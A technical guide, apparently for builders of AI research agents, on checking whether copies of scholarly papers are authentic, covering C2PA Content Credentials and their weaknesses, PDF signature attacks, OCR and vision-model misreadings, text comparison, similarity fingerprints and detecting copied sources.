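The claim also separates statements the signer makes from statements it gathered elsewhere, such as details a user typed in. The specification attributes only the first group to the signer, so if a title and DOI are in the second group, the agent should treat them as unconfirmed even when the signature is valid.

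### Validating a manifest

1. Find the manifest. Most are inside the file, but a file or web page may link to one stored elsewhere, and a soft binding may lead to one in a repository. If several programs have added manifests, start with the last, because its hash is the one that should match the current file.
2. Check the signature on the claim with the public key in the certificate.
3. Check that the certificate was valid at the time of signing and that its issuer has not revoked it. A timestamp from an independent service should give the time of signing.
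4. Check whether the certificate comes from an authority on a trust list.
5. Compute the hash of each assertion and compare it with the one in the claim.
6. Compute the hash of the file, leaving out the listed bytes, and compare it with the hard binding.

Free software can do all these checks. The agent should run it on the file itself rather than rely on a "verified" badge on a mirror's page, which is only an image.

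C2PA grades the manifest and the file separately. A manifest is "well-formed" if it follows the specification, "valid" if its signature and certificate also pass, and "trusted" if the signer is also on a trust list. The file passes only if its hash matches the one recorded in the manifest. An agent that checks only the manifest's grade could accept an altered file that still contains the original, trusted manifest.

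A "trusted" manifest may show only that a certain company's camera or editing program produced the file, because C2PA's own trust list, introduced with version 2.0 in 2024, covers certificates for hardware and software, not for people or organisations. Somebody who altered the trial report could delete the journal's manifest, then save the PDF in an approved program that adds a new one. *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking* (2026) describes such replacements as re-signing attacks. The new manifest would be valid and trusted, and the file's hash would match. The agent would notice the problem only if it checked whether the signer was the journal's publisher.

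To tell whether a signature belongs to a particular publisher, an agent needs a list of publishers' certificates. IPTC, a standards body for the news media, works with a group called Project Origin to maintain a list of verified news publishers whose certificates C2PA software can use. There doesn't seem to be an equivalent list for scholarly publishers. But the C2PA specification lets users add their own certificate authorities or keep an "address book" of individual signers they trust, so the people who run an agent could collect certificates from publishers' official sites.

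### What each result means

| Result | What it shows | What the agent should do |
|---|---|---|
| Everything passes, and the signer is the work's publisher | The publisher's key signed this file, and the protected bytes have not changed | Use the copy, after checking for corrections and retractions |
| Everything passes, but the signer is unknown or unconnected with the work | Somebody signed this file, and the protected bytes have not changed since | Treat the copy as unsigned |
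| The publisher's manifest passes, but the file's hash does not match | The file has changed since the publisher signed it | Use the manifest to identify the work, then find the official copy or compare the text |
| The signature fails | Someone or something has changed the manifest | Ignore what the manifest states |
| There is no manifest | Very little, unless this publisher signs all its files | Go on to the other checks |

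A signer the agent doesn't recognize may still be legitimate. Researchers might sign a preprint with their own key, for example, and the agent could accept the signature if their university's site listed that key. Without such a link between the key and the researchers, the signature isn't evidence that the copy is authentic, because a forger, such as the company behind the cloned Elsevier and Springer journals, could presumably get a certificate too.

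A mismatched hash can have the same harmless causes as a mismatch with a registry. It may be even weaker evidence of tampering, because a forger can easily delete the manifest, which attracts less attention than leaving a broken one in the file.

### PDFs, web pages and plain text

In a PDF, the manifest is an attached file inside the document. A program that later edits the PDF can add a second manifest that refers back to the first. A PDF can have both a manifest and an ordinary signature. C2PA's *Content Authenticity for PDF* (2021) explains that the program then has to add the manifest first and reserve a gap of known size for the signature. The manifest's hash leaves out that gap, so adding the signature later doesn't change the hash.

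Version 2.3 of the specification added plain text, and version 2.4, from April 2026, has three methods for text files. Encypher, a company that sells signing services and maintains a free library for these methods, describes them as follows:

- For plain text, software writes the manifest as invisible Unicode characters at the end. There are 256 of these characters, one for each possible value of a byte, so a 10-kilobyte manifest becomes about 10,000 invisible characters.
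- For structured text, such as source code or XML, a comment or header contains the manifest or a link to it. *c2pa_structured_text*, a separate library, implements this method too.
- For a web page, the manifest or a link to it goes in the head of the HTML, which browsers don't display.

An agent's ordinary tools could easily lose all three. Software that converts web pages to text normally discards the head and the comments. It may also remove invisible characters, because attackers can use them to hide instructions to a language model. Even if the manifest survives, a changed line break makes the hash fail. As with a registered hash, the agent therefore needs the whole original file, not extracted text or a stored snippet.

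### Changed PDFs with valid signatures

An ordinary PDF signature covers a range of bytes, normally the whole file except the space that holds the signature. Programs can add changes at the end of a PDF file, for example to let a second person sign a contract without invalidating the first signature. The PDF viewer then has to check whether the additions are harmless.

Researchers at Ruhr University Bochum in Germany showed in 2019 that they could change what signed PDFs displayed and most of the PDF viewers they tested would still report a valid signature. Some attacks added new content in a form that the viewer did not detect as a change. Others damaged the signature data so that the viewer could not complete the check but still reported the signature as valid.

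In 2021 the Bochum group published attacks exploiting changes that the PDF format allows after signing. In one type, the attacker hides a second text in the document before sending it to be signed. The signer sees only the harmless text, and the attacker later makes a small addition that reveals the hidden one. Another type targets certified documents, which are signed PDFs whose author allows certain later changes. The attacker uses permitted comments to cover parts of the document.

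None of these attacks broke the cryptography. Adobe and other developers released fixes for their viewers, but an agent that checks signatures with an old or unmaintained software library may still be vulnerable. An agent can avoid most of these attacks by reading only what the signer signed. It should confirm that the signed range starts at the first byte and skips only the signature, then cut off everything after that range. This leaves the complete document as it was at signing. The agent should also look at the pages as images, because extracted text can include hidden words that the signer never saw.

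The agent can remove a library's stamp from the end of a genuine copy in the same way, using the signed range to find exactly where to cut. PDF signatures are most useful for official documents. For example, the US Government Publishing Office signs its PDFs of federal laws.

### Weaknesses in Content Credentials

C2PA (2025) points out that it built the standard from established, "battle-tested" technologies, including the type of certificate that secure websites use. In *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media*, Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues (2026) agree that the cryptography is well established but criticize how the standard combines these technologies. Their team, mostly from the University of Maryland, Baltimore County, tested validation programs and used formal methods to analyze mathematically every way an attacker could interfere with an exchange of messages. They concluded that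 the system does not yet meet its security goals.

The most serious problem is that the specification doesn't require validators to check whether a certificate has been revoked. An issuer can revoke a certificate if someone steals or misuses the signing key. C2PA made the revocation check optional because asking an issuer about a certificate can reveal what a person is looking at.

The photographer Adam Horshack found a way to make the Nikon Z6 III sign an AI-generated image as if the camera had taken it. Nikon revoked the certificate, but months later Adobe's validator still reported the image's signature as valid. Another approved validator, Verifieddit, reported it as invalid, and neither result included the revocation.

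Timestamps are unreliable too. The timestamp refers to the signature but isn't covered by it, so someone can replace it. Golaszewski and colleagues did this to an image, and the validators displayed the new date without a warning. An agent therefore shouldn't use the timestamp to decide which of two versions of a paper is newer.

Bytes that the hash doesn't cover are another weak point. Google's Pixel 10 Pro leaves a photo's location out of the hash so that people can delete the location for privacy. The researchers put a false location in one photo, and an approved validator displayed it. An agent should check whether the hash covers a part of a file before relying on that part.

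Papers remain in use for decades, so it matters how long a credential stays valid. According to the specification, software can indefinitely validate a signature that has a trusted timestamp. But an image from a pilot by Arizona's Secretary of State passed validation in January 2025 and failed a year later, although nobody had changed the file. Golaszewski and colleagues attribute at least some failures of this kind to expired certificates, which are not evidence of tampering.

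The full study examined version 2.2 of the C2PA specification. C2PA adopted some of the researchers' suggestions in version 2.3 but did not address the remaining concerns in version 2.4. Until it does, an agent should check for revocation itself and be cautious when two validators disagree.

Microsoft's assessment is more favourable but also has firm limits. Young, Vaughan and colleagues (2026), in *Media Integrity and Authentication*, considered images, audio and video that have a manifest, a watermark and a fingerprint, and listed 60 possible combinations of results. Only 20 gave high confidence that a file was the one its source had signed. These came down to two situations: either the attached manifest passed and its hash matched the file, or a watermark led to a stored manifest whose hash matched. A watermark or fingerprint alone was never enough. (Microsoft helped found C2PA, so its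 report is unlikely to understate the system's strengths.)

The manifest's statements can be inaccurate even when the match is perfect. Young and colleagues distinguish between signing on a well-protected server and signing on a personal computer, whose owner can tamper with the signing program and make it sign false statements. Journals would probably sign on their own servers or a supplier's, which is safer. Even then, provenance alone can't establish whether content is true, as C2PA acknowledges in its introduction to the standard.

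True statements in a manifest can also mislead. Young and colleagues describe an attack in which someone uses an AI tool to make a trivial change to a genuine photograph, and the tool accurately records that AI was used. A crude checker then labels the whole photograph as AI-generated. Something similar could happen by accident if a researcher used an AI tool to remove a speck of dust from the margin of a microscope image in a paper. The agent should check what changed, and where, before it doubts the image.

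### Credentials that disappear

According to C2PA's security guidance, the system does not protect against complete removal of a manifest. Removal often happens by accident. In March 2025 The Scholarly Kitchen published an article by Todd Carpenter of NISO that recommended Content Credentials for research images. Carpenter had added credentials to the picture at the top of the article and invited readers to check them with an online tool. When he tried this after publication, the check failed because WordPress, the site's publishing software, had removed the credentials when it processed the image. He added a note about the failure and a screenshot of what readers should have seen.

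The image came from the article's official page, and its author wanted the credentials included, so an agent that treated the missing manifest as a sign of tampering would have been wrong. Taking a screenshot of a signed image or converting a PDF with software that doesn't support credentials also removes them.

Credentials that stay attached to a file may still have no effect if people don't check them. Carpenter recalls that in 2023 Adobe was criticized for selling AI-generated images of the war in Gaza. The files had credentials that disclosed the use of AI, but people did not know to look for them. An agent could at least check every file automatically.

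### Scholarly publishing in late 2026

Content Credentials are spreading in other fields. In February 2026 C2PA reported that more than 6,000 member and affiliate organisations had live applications of them. This figure doesn't measure how many files are signed, and most of the uses C2PA mentions are for photos and video. Young and colleagues expected most files to have no credentials until adoption grows.

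Scholarly publishers are still mostly discussing the idea. Carpenter reported that the STM Association, the main trade body for academic publishers, was exploring a possible pilot and had commissioned a report on image integrity. No pilot results seem to have appeared by late 2026. The proposal was mainly about research images, such as photographs of gels and cells, so even a successful pilot might not lead to signed articles. Carpenter expected the proposal to need cooperation from the makers of laboratory instruments and image software, the companies that run submission systems, and the publishers, since any of them could break the chain of provenance.

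More recent work has focused on how AI systems use papers. In June 2026 The Scholarly Kitchen reported on a workshop in Cambridge that proposed new standards work on provenance and attribution in scholarly AI tools. STM and the research organisation Ithaka S+R have since begun a study of how agents should get access to scholarly content. Either project could lead to signed papers, but neither has yet.

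### What a missing credential means

In 2026, a paper's lack of Content Credentials is not a reason to distrust it, as the invented trial shows. For media in general, C2PA's introduction to the standard answers "Maybe" to the question "Should I distrust media without Content Credentials?"

Suppose that of 1,000 copies like the one on the mirror, 50 are altered and 950 are faithful. None of the altered copies has a valid credential from the publisher, and the agent finds that its copy has none either. How much more likely this makes an alteration depends on how many of the faithful copies also lack one.

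| Publisher's practice | Faithful copies without a credential | Chance that a copy without one is altered |
|---|---|---|
| Almost no signing (1 faithful copy in 1,000 has a credential) | 949 of 950 | 50 ÷ 999 = 5.0% |
| Signs everything, but half the copies lose the credential | 475 of 950 | 50 ÷ 525 = 9.5% |
| Signs everything, and a tenth of the copies lose it | 95 of 950 | 50 ÷ 145 = 34% |

In the first case, which is closest to the present situation, the missing credential leaves the chance at 5%, where it was before the agent looked. In the last case, it raises the chance to 34%, which would be a good reason to look for another copy. The second case shows how much information publishing software destroys when it strips credentials, even if the publisher has signed every file.

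A valid Content Credential is useful even if few publishers sign their files. According to C2PA, someone who knows a publisher can use its credentials to tell that a file came from that publisher and that nobody has manipulated it. This is right, subject to the qualifications about revocation and unprotected bytes. Even if the trial's journal were the only one that signed its PDFs, an agent could confirm that a signed copy from any mirror was authentic.

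*Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking* summarises joint guidance in which national cybersecurity agencies say that the effectiveness of Content Credentials depends on wide adoption. That is true of the internet as a whole, where a reader usually doesn't know whether a source signs its files. But an agent that has already identified the journal needs to know only that journal's practice. A journal could therefore make missing credentials informative for its own articles, even if other journals don't sign theirs. It would have to sign every PDF, announce the date it started, and make sure its own website didn't strip the credentials.

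## Comparing the text when the files differ

When two files have different hashes, comparing their texts can show whether the difference matters. An agent needs to do this when it has only unofficial copies, such as the mirror's PDF and the colleague's stamped PDF in the invented trial, or when it has taken notes from one copy and then finds a better one.

### From two files to a list of differences

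1. Extract the text from both files with the same tool and the same settings.
2. Normalise both texts by rejoining words split across lines, reducing runs of spaces to one, and giving variant characters, such as curly quotes, a single form.
3. Set aside cover pages, download stamps and running heads.
4. Align the texts with an ordinary comparison program, which finds the passages they share and lists everything else.
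5. Inspect every changed number, unit, negation, table cell and reference first, and changes of wording afterwards.
6. Look at the page itself wherever an important difference remains.

For the two copies of the trial report, the list would have one entry, 0.97 against 0.67. It would not show which figure is right. If one copy is a preprint, the list will be much longer for legitimate reasons.

Using the same tool on both files matters because extraction tools can produce very different text from the same PDF. *Layout-Guided Masking for GROBID* (Foppiano, Khamassi and Gupta, 2026) compared the output of five tools on 4,521 PubMed Central articles with the publishers' own XML. GROBID, a standard tool for scientific papers, reads the character codes stored in the PDF, while the other four work mainly from an image of the page. The table gives the share of characters in the main text that each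 tool got wrong, counting missing and misplaced passages as well as misread letters.

| Tool | Bioinformatics articles | Materials science articles |
|---|---|---|
| GROBID | 10.0% | 7.5% |
| GROBID with the researchers' extension | 6.9% | 6.1% |
| MinerU | 6.6% | 16.5% |
| dots.ocr | 10.1% | 5.7% |
| olmOCR | 11.8% | 8.0% |
| Docling | 10.2% | 32.0% |

Even at a 6% error rate, the text of a 6,000-word article would have about 2,000 wrong characters. If the agent read each copy with a different tool, one changed digit would be hard to find among these errors. If it used the same tool for both, most of the errors would be the same in both texts and wouldn't show up as differences, unless one copy is a scan and the other isn't.

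Normalising too much can destroy evidence. The agent must keep decimal points, minus signs and percent signs. One common form of Unicode normalisation turns superscripts into ordinary digits, so 10³ becomes 103. Keeping the original characters alongside the normalised ones is safest.

An agent checks first for the errors that could do the most harm. To score document parsers, Doulcet and colleagues ranked a flipped negation or swapped column headers as critical, a visibly missing value as major, and a typo as minor. Writing 1,250 as 1250 deserves no penalty, but writing it as 1,350 deserves a substantial one. They describe the ranking as their own expert judgment, not a measurement.

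Software doesn't automatically treat a changed number as a serious difference. An earlier version of one scoring program treated a change from 35 to 3.5 in a table as rewording, and it penalised such changes heavily enough in only 56% of 45 test tables. A new rule raised this to 98%. An agent's comparison program should therefore flag any difference that involves a digit, a decimal point or a sign, even if only one character changes.

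### Fingerprints that tolerate small changes

A similarity fingerprint is a short code that stays the same, or nearly the same, when a text changes slightly. Search engines and archives use these codes to find copies among millions of documents, because comparing every pair in full would take too long.

MinHash, a widely used method, starts by cutting a text into overlapping sequences of words. Hyland, a software company, gives the example of "The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy dog", which contains five sequences of five words. The overlap between two texts is the number of distinct sequences they share divided by the number of distinct sequences in the two texts combined.

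To estimate the overlap without storing every sequence, a program hashes all the sequences in a text and keeps only the smallest value. It repeats this with, say, 128 different hash functions and stores the 128 results as a "sketch". For each function, the smallest value across both texts is equally likely to come from any of the sequences. The probability that the two texts have the same smallest value therefore equals their overlap, so the share of values that match is an estimate of the overlap. A software library documented on pkg.go.dev uses 128 values by default and gives the standard error as about 1/(2√k) for k values, which is 0.044 for 128.

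This is far too coarse to detect a small edit. The 6,000-word trial report has 5,996 five-word sequences. Changing 0.97 to 0.67 alters the five sequences that contain it, so the two copies share 5,991 sequences out of 6,001 different ones, an overlap of 0.998. All 128 values match with a probability of (5,991/6,001)¹²⁸, or about 81%, so in four cases out of five the sketches of the true and false reports are identical. (The calculation assumes that all the sequences are distinct and that the changed word is not within four words of either end.)

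Harmless differences have a much larger effect:

| Difference between the copies | Overlap | Chance that the 128-value sketches are identical |
|---|---|---|
| One changed number | 0.998 | 81% |
| An added cover page of 250 words | 0.96 | 0.5% |
| A scan with one word in 20 misread at random | 0.63 | Practically zero |

An agent that ranked copies by similarity would prefer the false report to a genuine one with a cover page.

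ISO 24138 (International Organization for Standardization, 2024) defines the International Standard Content Code (ISCC), which combines several codes computed from a file. Its Instance-Code matches only identical data, while its Text-Code also matches similar text. If two files have the same Text-Code but different Instance-Codes, they probably present the same text, but the agent should still compare the texts in full because a small change in wording may not change the Text-Code.

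Titusz Pan's *ISCC-UNIT Content-Code Text*, a draft of the Text-Code rules, requires the code to survive format conversion and "minor edits". The software removes spaces and punctuation, converts capitals to lowercase, cuts the result into overlapping sequences of 13 characters and applies MinHash. Changing one digit alters 13 of roughly 30,000 sequences in the trial report, so the code would usually stay the same. Losing a decimal point, a percent sign or a hyphen used as a minus sign can't change the code, because the software removes these characters before calculating it. The converted accounts in which 11.00 per cent became 1100 would therefore have the same Text-Code as an accurate conversion.

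Fingerprints are still useful for finding a second copy to compare, or for confirming that a file without a title page is a particular paper.

### Checks that need only one copy

An agent with only one copy can check whether the figures in it agree with each other. In the invented trial, the confidence interval given with the hazard ratio of 0.67 fits a ratio of 0.97 instead. If the report also gives 792 deaths with the drug and 816 in a comparison group of the same size, and most patients in both groups survived, the hazard ratio should be close to 792 ÷ 816, or 0.97. The interval also implies a p-value of about 0.55, so a sentence saying that the drug made no significant difference fits 0.97 but not 0.67.

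A careful forger would also change the interval, to about 0.61–0.74, and would then have to change the death counts, the p-value, the abstract and the discussion to match. Each extra figure in the report is another one the forger might miss, but someone with a language model could probably make them all agree within an hour. Passing these checks is therefore weak evidence that nobody has altered the copy.

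Similar arithmetic works for many papers. Percentages should match the counts they come from, and columns should add up to their totals. The mean of 20 whole-number scores must be a multiple of 0.05, so a reported mean of 3.47 is impossible. Results should also agree wherever the paper repeats them.

Some of this can be automated. Böschen (2026), in *Extraction of tabulated statistical results with tableParser*, describes free software that extracts statistical tests from tables so that a program can check them for completeness and consistency. It works best on XML, web pages and Word files. With PDFs, it often extracts tables incorrectly and can't detect captions or footnotes, which often explain the table's symbols. An agent with a choice of formats should run these checks on the XML.

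A check can fail even when the copy is accurate, because authors make arithmetic mistakes, and rounding or an unusual statistical method can make correct figures look inconsistent. The agent needs a second copy, or at least the free abstract on the publisher's site, to find out whether the original has the same inconsistency.

### Scanners that change numbers

Inconsistencies within the documents exposed one of the best-known cases of accidental damage. *Xerox scanners/photocopiers randomly alter numbers in scanned documents* (Kriesel, 2013) describes a building plan that came out of a Xerox machine with one room labelled as about 22 square metres and a much larger room next to it as 14. In a scanned cost table, a 65 had become an 85, which someone noticed because the costs were supposed to be in ascending order.

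Text recognition was switched off, so the machines had changed the picture itself. To save space, they cut the page into small patches, grouped patches that looked alike, and stored one patch for each group. When the software grouped a 6 with an 8, it printed a sharp 8 in place of the 6. Xerox first advised customers to use a higher quality setting, but Kriesel reproduced the errors with that setting too. The company then confirmed an eight-year-old bug in its software and issued fixes for hundreds of thousands of machines.

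The original digit is no longer in the file, so an agent can't detect such an error by examining the page more closely. Scanning the original again on the same machine may not help either. One of the machines Kriesel tried produced different errors on each run, but another made the same errors every time, so two of its scans would have agreed on the wrong number. The agent needs a copy made on different equipment.

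More often the image is right and the text extracted from it is wrong. *A Comparative Evaluation of Digitization Pipelines for Historiographical Sources* (2026) lists typical errors: software interleaves lines from neighbouring columns, reads commas as dots, and misreads superscript footnote numbers as other numbers. Footnotes often had the most errors, which makes it harder for an agent to follow references.

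One column error, the phrase "vegetative electron microscopy", has entered the scientific literature, although no such technique exists. *A weird phrase is plaguing scientific papers* (Snoswell, Witzenberger and El Masr, 2025) traced it to two papers from the 1950s, in which digitisation had joined "vegetative" in one column to "electron" in the next. The phrase reappeared in Iranian papers in 2017 and 2019, apparently through a translation error, because the Farsi words for "vegetative" and "scanning" differ by one dot. By April 2025 it was in 22 papers. When the researchers gave language models passages from the original papers to complete, GPT-3 consistently produced the phrase, and the error persisted in GPT-4o and Claude 3.5.

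Comparing copies would expose the error in the 1950s papers, since the printed pages don't contain the phrase. It wouldn't reveal a problem in most of the later papers, because the phrase is in the published versions.

### AI readers that correct the page

Many agents now read page images with vision-language models, which recognise text and predict likely words at the same time. These models sometimes output a likely word instead of the one on the page.

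*Do VLMs Read or Rewrite?* (Lee, Ak and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 systems on 1,455 printed pages of web text in which about 5% of the characters had been altered. One test on English pages scrambled the inner letters of some words, as in "prbolem" for "problem". Two traditional recognition programs and Google's Gemini-3-Flash never restored the original word. Qwen3.5-4B, a small general model, restored 27% of the scrambled words, and olmOCR-2-7B, a model built for reading documents, restored 59%. One model also made 7.3 times as many errors on the unaltered words as it had on a clean page.

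*Reading or Guessing?* found a similar contrast in old books. Karamolegkou, Angleraud and colleagues (2026) altered characters in Ancient Greek and Arabic text, and the error rates of five vision-language models rose by 11 to 42 percentage points, against 3 to 6 for two traditional programs. The models may have been correcting the altered characters, or they may have misread unfamiliar letter sequences. On real scans, the models' errors were more likely than the traditional programs' to be valid words, which a spelling check would miss. Traditional software is not always more accurate, though. Tesseract had the highest error rate on the Arabic books, while Kraken, which its developers had trained on similar books, had the lowest.

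These experiments mostly altered words, but numbers may be at greater risk because a model can seldom infer a digit from the surrounding text. *Visual Merit or Linguistic Crutch?* (2026) tested models on random text, which they could not predict from context. Models with about 97% to 98% precision on ordinary text lost 40 to 60 points, while systems that keep recognition separate from language prediction held up. Strong commercial models also make such mistakes. In an example from *How Far Is Document Parsing from Solved?*, Gemini-3.1-Pro read a clearly legible "+11%" as 112%.

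A model that corrects what it reads can hide a real difference between two copies or introduce a false one. The agent should therefore confirm any important number with a second tool of a different type, such as a traditional optical character recognition (OCR) program.

### Text that readers cannot see

The text that software extracts from a PDF can differ from the text people see on the page. The file stores each character as a code. A font determines the shape displayed for that code, and extraction tools usually use a table in the file to convert the code to a character. The shape and the extracted character normally match, but someone could build a file that displays 0.97 and yields 0.67 when an agent extracts the text.

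A forger can also hide text more simply, by printing it in white, placing it outside the visible area of the page or putting it behind a picture. *A Technique for the Detection of PDF Tampering or Forgery* (Grobler, Makura and Venter, 2025) lists putting text behind a picture among known attacks on signed PDFs. But hidden text is usually innocent. Most searchable scans have an invisible layer of recognised text so that people can search and copy the words, and errors in that layer don't show on the page.

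The agent can check for a discrepancy by rendering each page as an image, as a PDF viewer does, running text recognition on the image, and comparing the result with the extracted text. This works well because the two methods tend to make different mistakes. Foppiano and colleagues found that a tool reading the stored codes gets most characters right but has trouble with word boundaries, especially around formulas, units and symbols. A tool reading the image detects the spaces but may misread or invent characters. If both methods give the same figure, such as 0.97, an extraction error is unlikely. If they differ, the agent should enlarge that part of the page and use the figure a human reader would see.

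Rendering can't expose errors in the picture itself, such as those from the Xerox machines. It also takes more computing than extraction, so an agent short of time could render only the pages with the figures it intends to cite.

### Hashing a PDF page by page

Grobler and colleagues propose a way to locate a change without a second copy. Their program has to process the PDF before anyone alters it. For each page, it computes a SHA-256 hash of the page object, the part of the file that describes the page. It also divides the page's drawing instructions into groups of 256 bytes, hashes each group, and combines these hashes into a single root, as a public log does with its entries. It then stores all these hashes, along with hashes of the document's overall structure and metadata, in a new copy of the PDF.

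To check the file later, the program recomputes the hashes and reports which pages and groups of bytes have changed. In the researchers' tests, it detected added, edited and deleted text and images, and changes to the metadata. After someone added a line to page 2 of one file, for example, it reported changes in page 2 and the first two groups, whereas an ordinary file hash can't show where a file has changed.

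The tests were small, and the researchers made all the edits in Adobe Acrobat, so the results may not hold for other editing programs. The program's design prevents it from detecting added scripts or font changes, and a substituted font could in principle alter the digits that readers see. An insertion shifts every byte after it, so the program may mark the rest of the page as changed.

A more basic weakness is that the hashes are inside the file and involve no secret key, so a forger could change 0.97 to 0.67 and run the program again. The method would be much stronger if the publisher signed the hashes or listed them in a registry. For now it can't help an agent with ordinary papers, since publishers don't prepare their PDFs this way.

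### Telling accident from intent

The pattern of the differences can suggest how they arose. Accidental errors tend to be scattered through a copy, mostly in places that don't matter, with more of them where the print is faint or the layout complicated. They often replace a character with one of similar shape, such as 6 with 8, or produce nonsense. Deliberate changes are more likely to be few, to read smoothly and to favour one conclusion. The clearest sign of deliberate change is a set of differences that fit together, such as a new ratio with a matching interval, p-value and abstract, because a scanner would hardly ever produce one.

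If the mirror's PDF was exported directly from the publisher's typesetting software, nobody scanned it, so a wrong digit on the visible page is unlikely to be a scanning error. If the digit is wrong only in the extracted text, the extraction tool is the most likely cause.

A single wrong digit in a scan usually can't show whether the error was accidental or deliberate. Suppose the trial report contains 2,000 digits. If an accident changed one at random, it would hit one of the two decimals in the main result only once in 1,000 times, whereas a forger would target that result. This favours forgery by about 1,000 to 1. But if accidental one-digit errors are 1,000 times as common as deliberate ones, the two explanations are equally likely, and nobody has measured how common either is. The unchanged interval hints at an accident, since a forger had good reason to change it too.

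Strange wording is also hard to interpret. According to Retraction Watch (2025), investigators of research fraud treat the phrase "vegetative electron microscopy" as a sign of paper mills, which are businesses that sell fabricated papers. But a bad scan or a mistranslation can produce the same phrase without any fraud. Elsevier at first defended the phrase in one of its journals as short for "electron microscopy of vegetative structures", although the paper was about bacterial cellulose, and later issued a correction.

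The agent should reject the wrong figure whatever its cause, but the likely cause affects what else it should doubt. If a scanner confused 6 and 8 once, other figures in the same scan are suspect. If someone deliberately changed a result, the agent should stop using other files from the same site until it has checked them against official copies. If it can't tell which happened, it should take both precautions and report that the copy contains an unexplained difference, without accusing anyone of forgery.

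## Checking a claim against other sources without counting copies twice

When an agent finds the same figure on five websites, their agreement is strong evidence if they obtained the figure separately, but they count as only one source if they all took it from the same file. Source dependence means that one source took its claim from another, or that both took it from a third.

### What agreement is worth

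If a yes-or-no claim seems equally likely to be true or false, its odds are 1 to 1. A source that is right 80% of the time will confirm the claim with probability 0.8 if it is true and 0.2 if it is false. Each independent confirmation from such a source therefore multiplies the odds by 0.8 ÷ 0.2 = 4, so five confirmations raise them to 4⁵, or 1,024 to 1.

If four of the sources copied the fifth, they would have repeated its answer whether it was right or wrong, so the odds stay at 4 to 1. An agent that treats the copies as independent sources will estimate the chance of error at about 0.1%, when it is 20%.

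Many sources fall between these extremes. For example, two reporters may start from the same press release, and one of them may also phone the investigators. Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, used a simple model to calculate the exact evidential value of partly dependent reports. In the model, a source learns the answer imperfectly and issues three reports, each of which may garble what it learned. Each report is right 65% of the time. The table shows how many independent reports the three are equivalent to when they agree.

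| Correlation between the reports' errors | Value of three agreeing reports |
|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 3.00 |
| 0.3 | 1.70 |
| 0.6 | 1.27 |
| 1 (pure copies) | 1.00 |

Even a correlation of 0.3 removes about two-thirds of what the extra two reports would have added.

Independent sources also have to be reliable. A source that is right half the time on a yes-or-no question multiplies the odds that a claim is true by 0.5 ÷ 0.5 = 1, so any number of such sources, even independent ones, leaves the odds unchanged.

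### Majority votes

Suppose five websites give the invented trial's hazard ratio as 0.67 because they all used the mirror's PDF, and only the official article gives 0.97. An agent that goes by majority vote would choose 0.67.

Giving more weight to reliable sources doesn't necessarily help. Suppose a figure has n equally likely wrong values, and a source is right with probability A. The source gives a particular value with probability A if that value is right and (1 − A)/n if it is wrong, so its report multiplies the odds for that value by nA/(1 − A). With ten possible wrong values, this factor is 40 for a website that is right 80% of the time, and 9,990 for the official article if it is 99.9% reliable about its own result.

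An agent that treats the five websites as independent multiplies their factors and gets 40⁵, or about 102 million, which favours their value over the official article's 0.97 by about 10,000 to 1. If the agent recognises them as one source, their combined factor is only 40, and the evidence favours 0.97 by 250 to 1.

Whether two sources are independent depends on the question. Two people who each read the official PDF can independently confirm what figure it contains, but not the drug's effect, because both rely on the same patients. A hundred accurate summaries of the article would still count as one source on the drug's effect, so the agent needs another trial to check it.

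### Inferring copying from shared errors

Websites often copy data without attribution. *Integrating Conflicting Data* (Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava, 2009) showed how to infer copying from the values that sources share. A question usually has one right answer and many wrong ones, so two accurate sources will often agree without copying, but they will seldom contain the same mistake independently.

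The calculation compares how likely a pattern is if the two sources are independent with how likely it is if one copied from the other. The later paper *Data Fusion* (Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava, 2015) uses A for each source's accuracy, c for the probability that a copier copies a given value instead of finding it separately, and n for the number of equally likely false values.

Two independent sources both give the true value with probability A². If one is a copier, it copies with probability c, and the copied value is true with probability A. Otherwise, it works independently. The total is cA + (1 − c)A², and dividing this by A² gives the likelihood ratio:

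c/A + (1 − c)

Two independent sources are both wrong with probability (1 − A)², and they choose the same wrong value one time in n, which gives (1 − A)²/n. With a copier, the probability is c(1 − A) + (1 − c)(1 − A)²/n. The likelihood ratio is:

cn/(1 − A) + (1 − c)

If the sources give different values, the copier can't have copied this one, so the ratio is 1 − c.

With A = 0.8, c = 0.8 and n = 10, a shared true value multiplies the odds of copying by 1.2, a shared false value multiplies them by 40.2, and a difference multiplies them by 0.2. One shared error is therefore about as strong evidence of copying as 20 shared correct values.

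Suppose two websites both quote the same ten figures from the trial report. If nine are right and the tenth is 0.67, the odds that the websites are dependent rise by a factor of 1.2⁹ × 40.2, or about 207. If all ten are right, the factor is only 6. (This treats the ten figures as separate pieces of evidence, which is generous if the websites took them from one table.)

A shared error is much weaker evidence of copying when there are few ways to be wrong. A yes-or-no question has only one wrong answer (n = 1), and the ratio drops from 40.2 to 4.2. Some mistakes are also more likely than others. Two people who scan the same faint page could both read 0.97 as 0.67 without seeing each other's work. Dong and colleagues extended the model to allow for common mistakes.

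Shared errors can expose copying even between inaccurate sources. In an example from *Scaling up Copy Detection* (2015), there are 50 possible false values, and two sources that are each wrong 80% of the time give the same value, which is almost certainly false. This match multiplies the odds of copying by about 49.

Uneven accuracy can also reveal that a source copied only some of its data. *Sailing the Information Ocean with Awareness of Currents* (2009) explains that such a source may be much more or much less accurate on the data it shares with another source than on the rest. A blog that reproduces a trial's statistics perfectly but gets basic facts about the disease wrong probably took the statistics from elsewhere.

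To detect copying, the method needs to know which values are false, but that depends on knowing who copied. Dong and colleagues therefore start with provisional answers, estimate who copied, recount the votes, and repeat until the answers stop changing.

In their example, five databases list the employers of five computer scientists. One database is entirely right, and two copied from another that has several errors. A majority vote gets three of the five employers wrong. At first, the method also assigns a probability of 0.87 to copying between the accurate database and an independent one, because they share three values. That probability drops to 0.18 once the method identifies those values as true. The method then gets four employers right, and all five once it also gives accurate databases more weight.

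A source suspected of copying still gets part of a vote, since it may have checked some values itself. Suppose three sources agree, each pair has a 40% chance of being dependent, and copiers copy 80% of their values. The first source then counts for one vote, the second for 1 − 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.68, and the third for 0.68², or about 0.46, which makes a total of about 2.14 votes.

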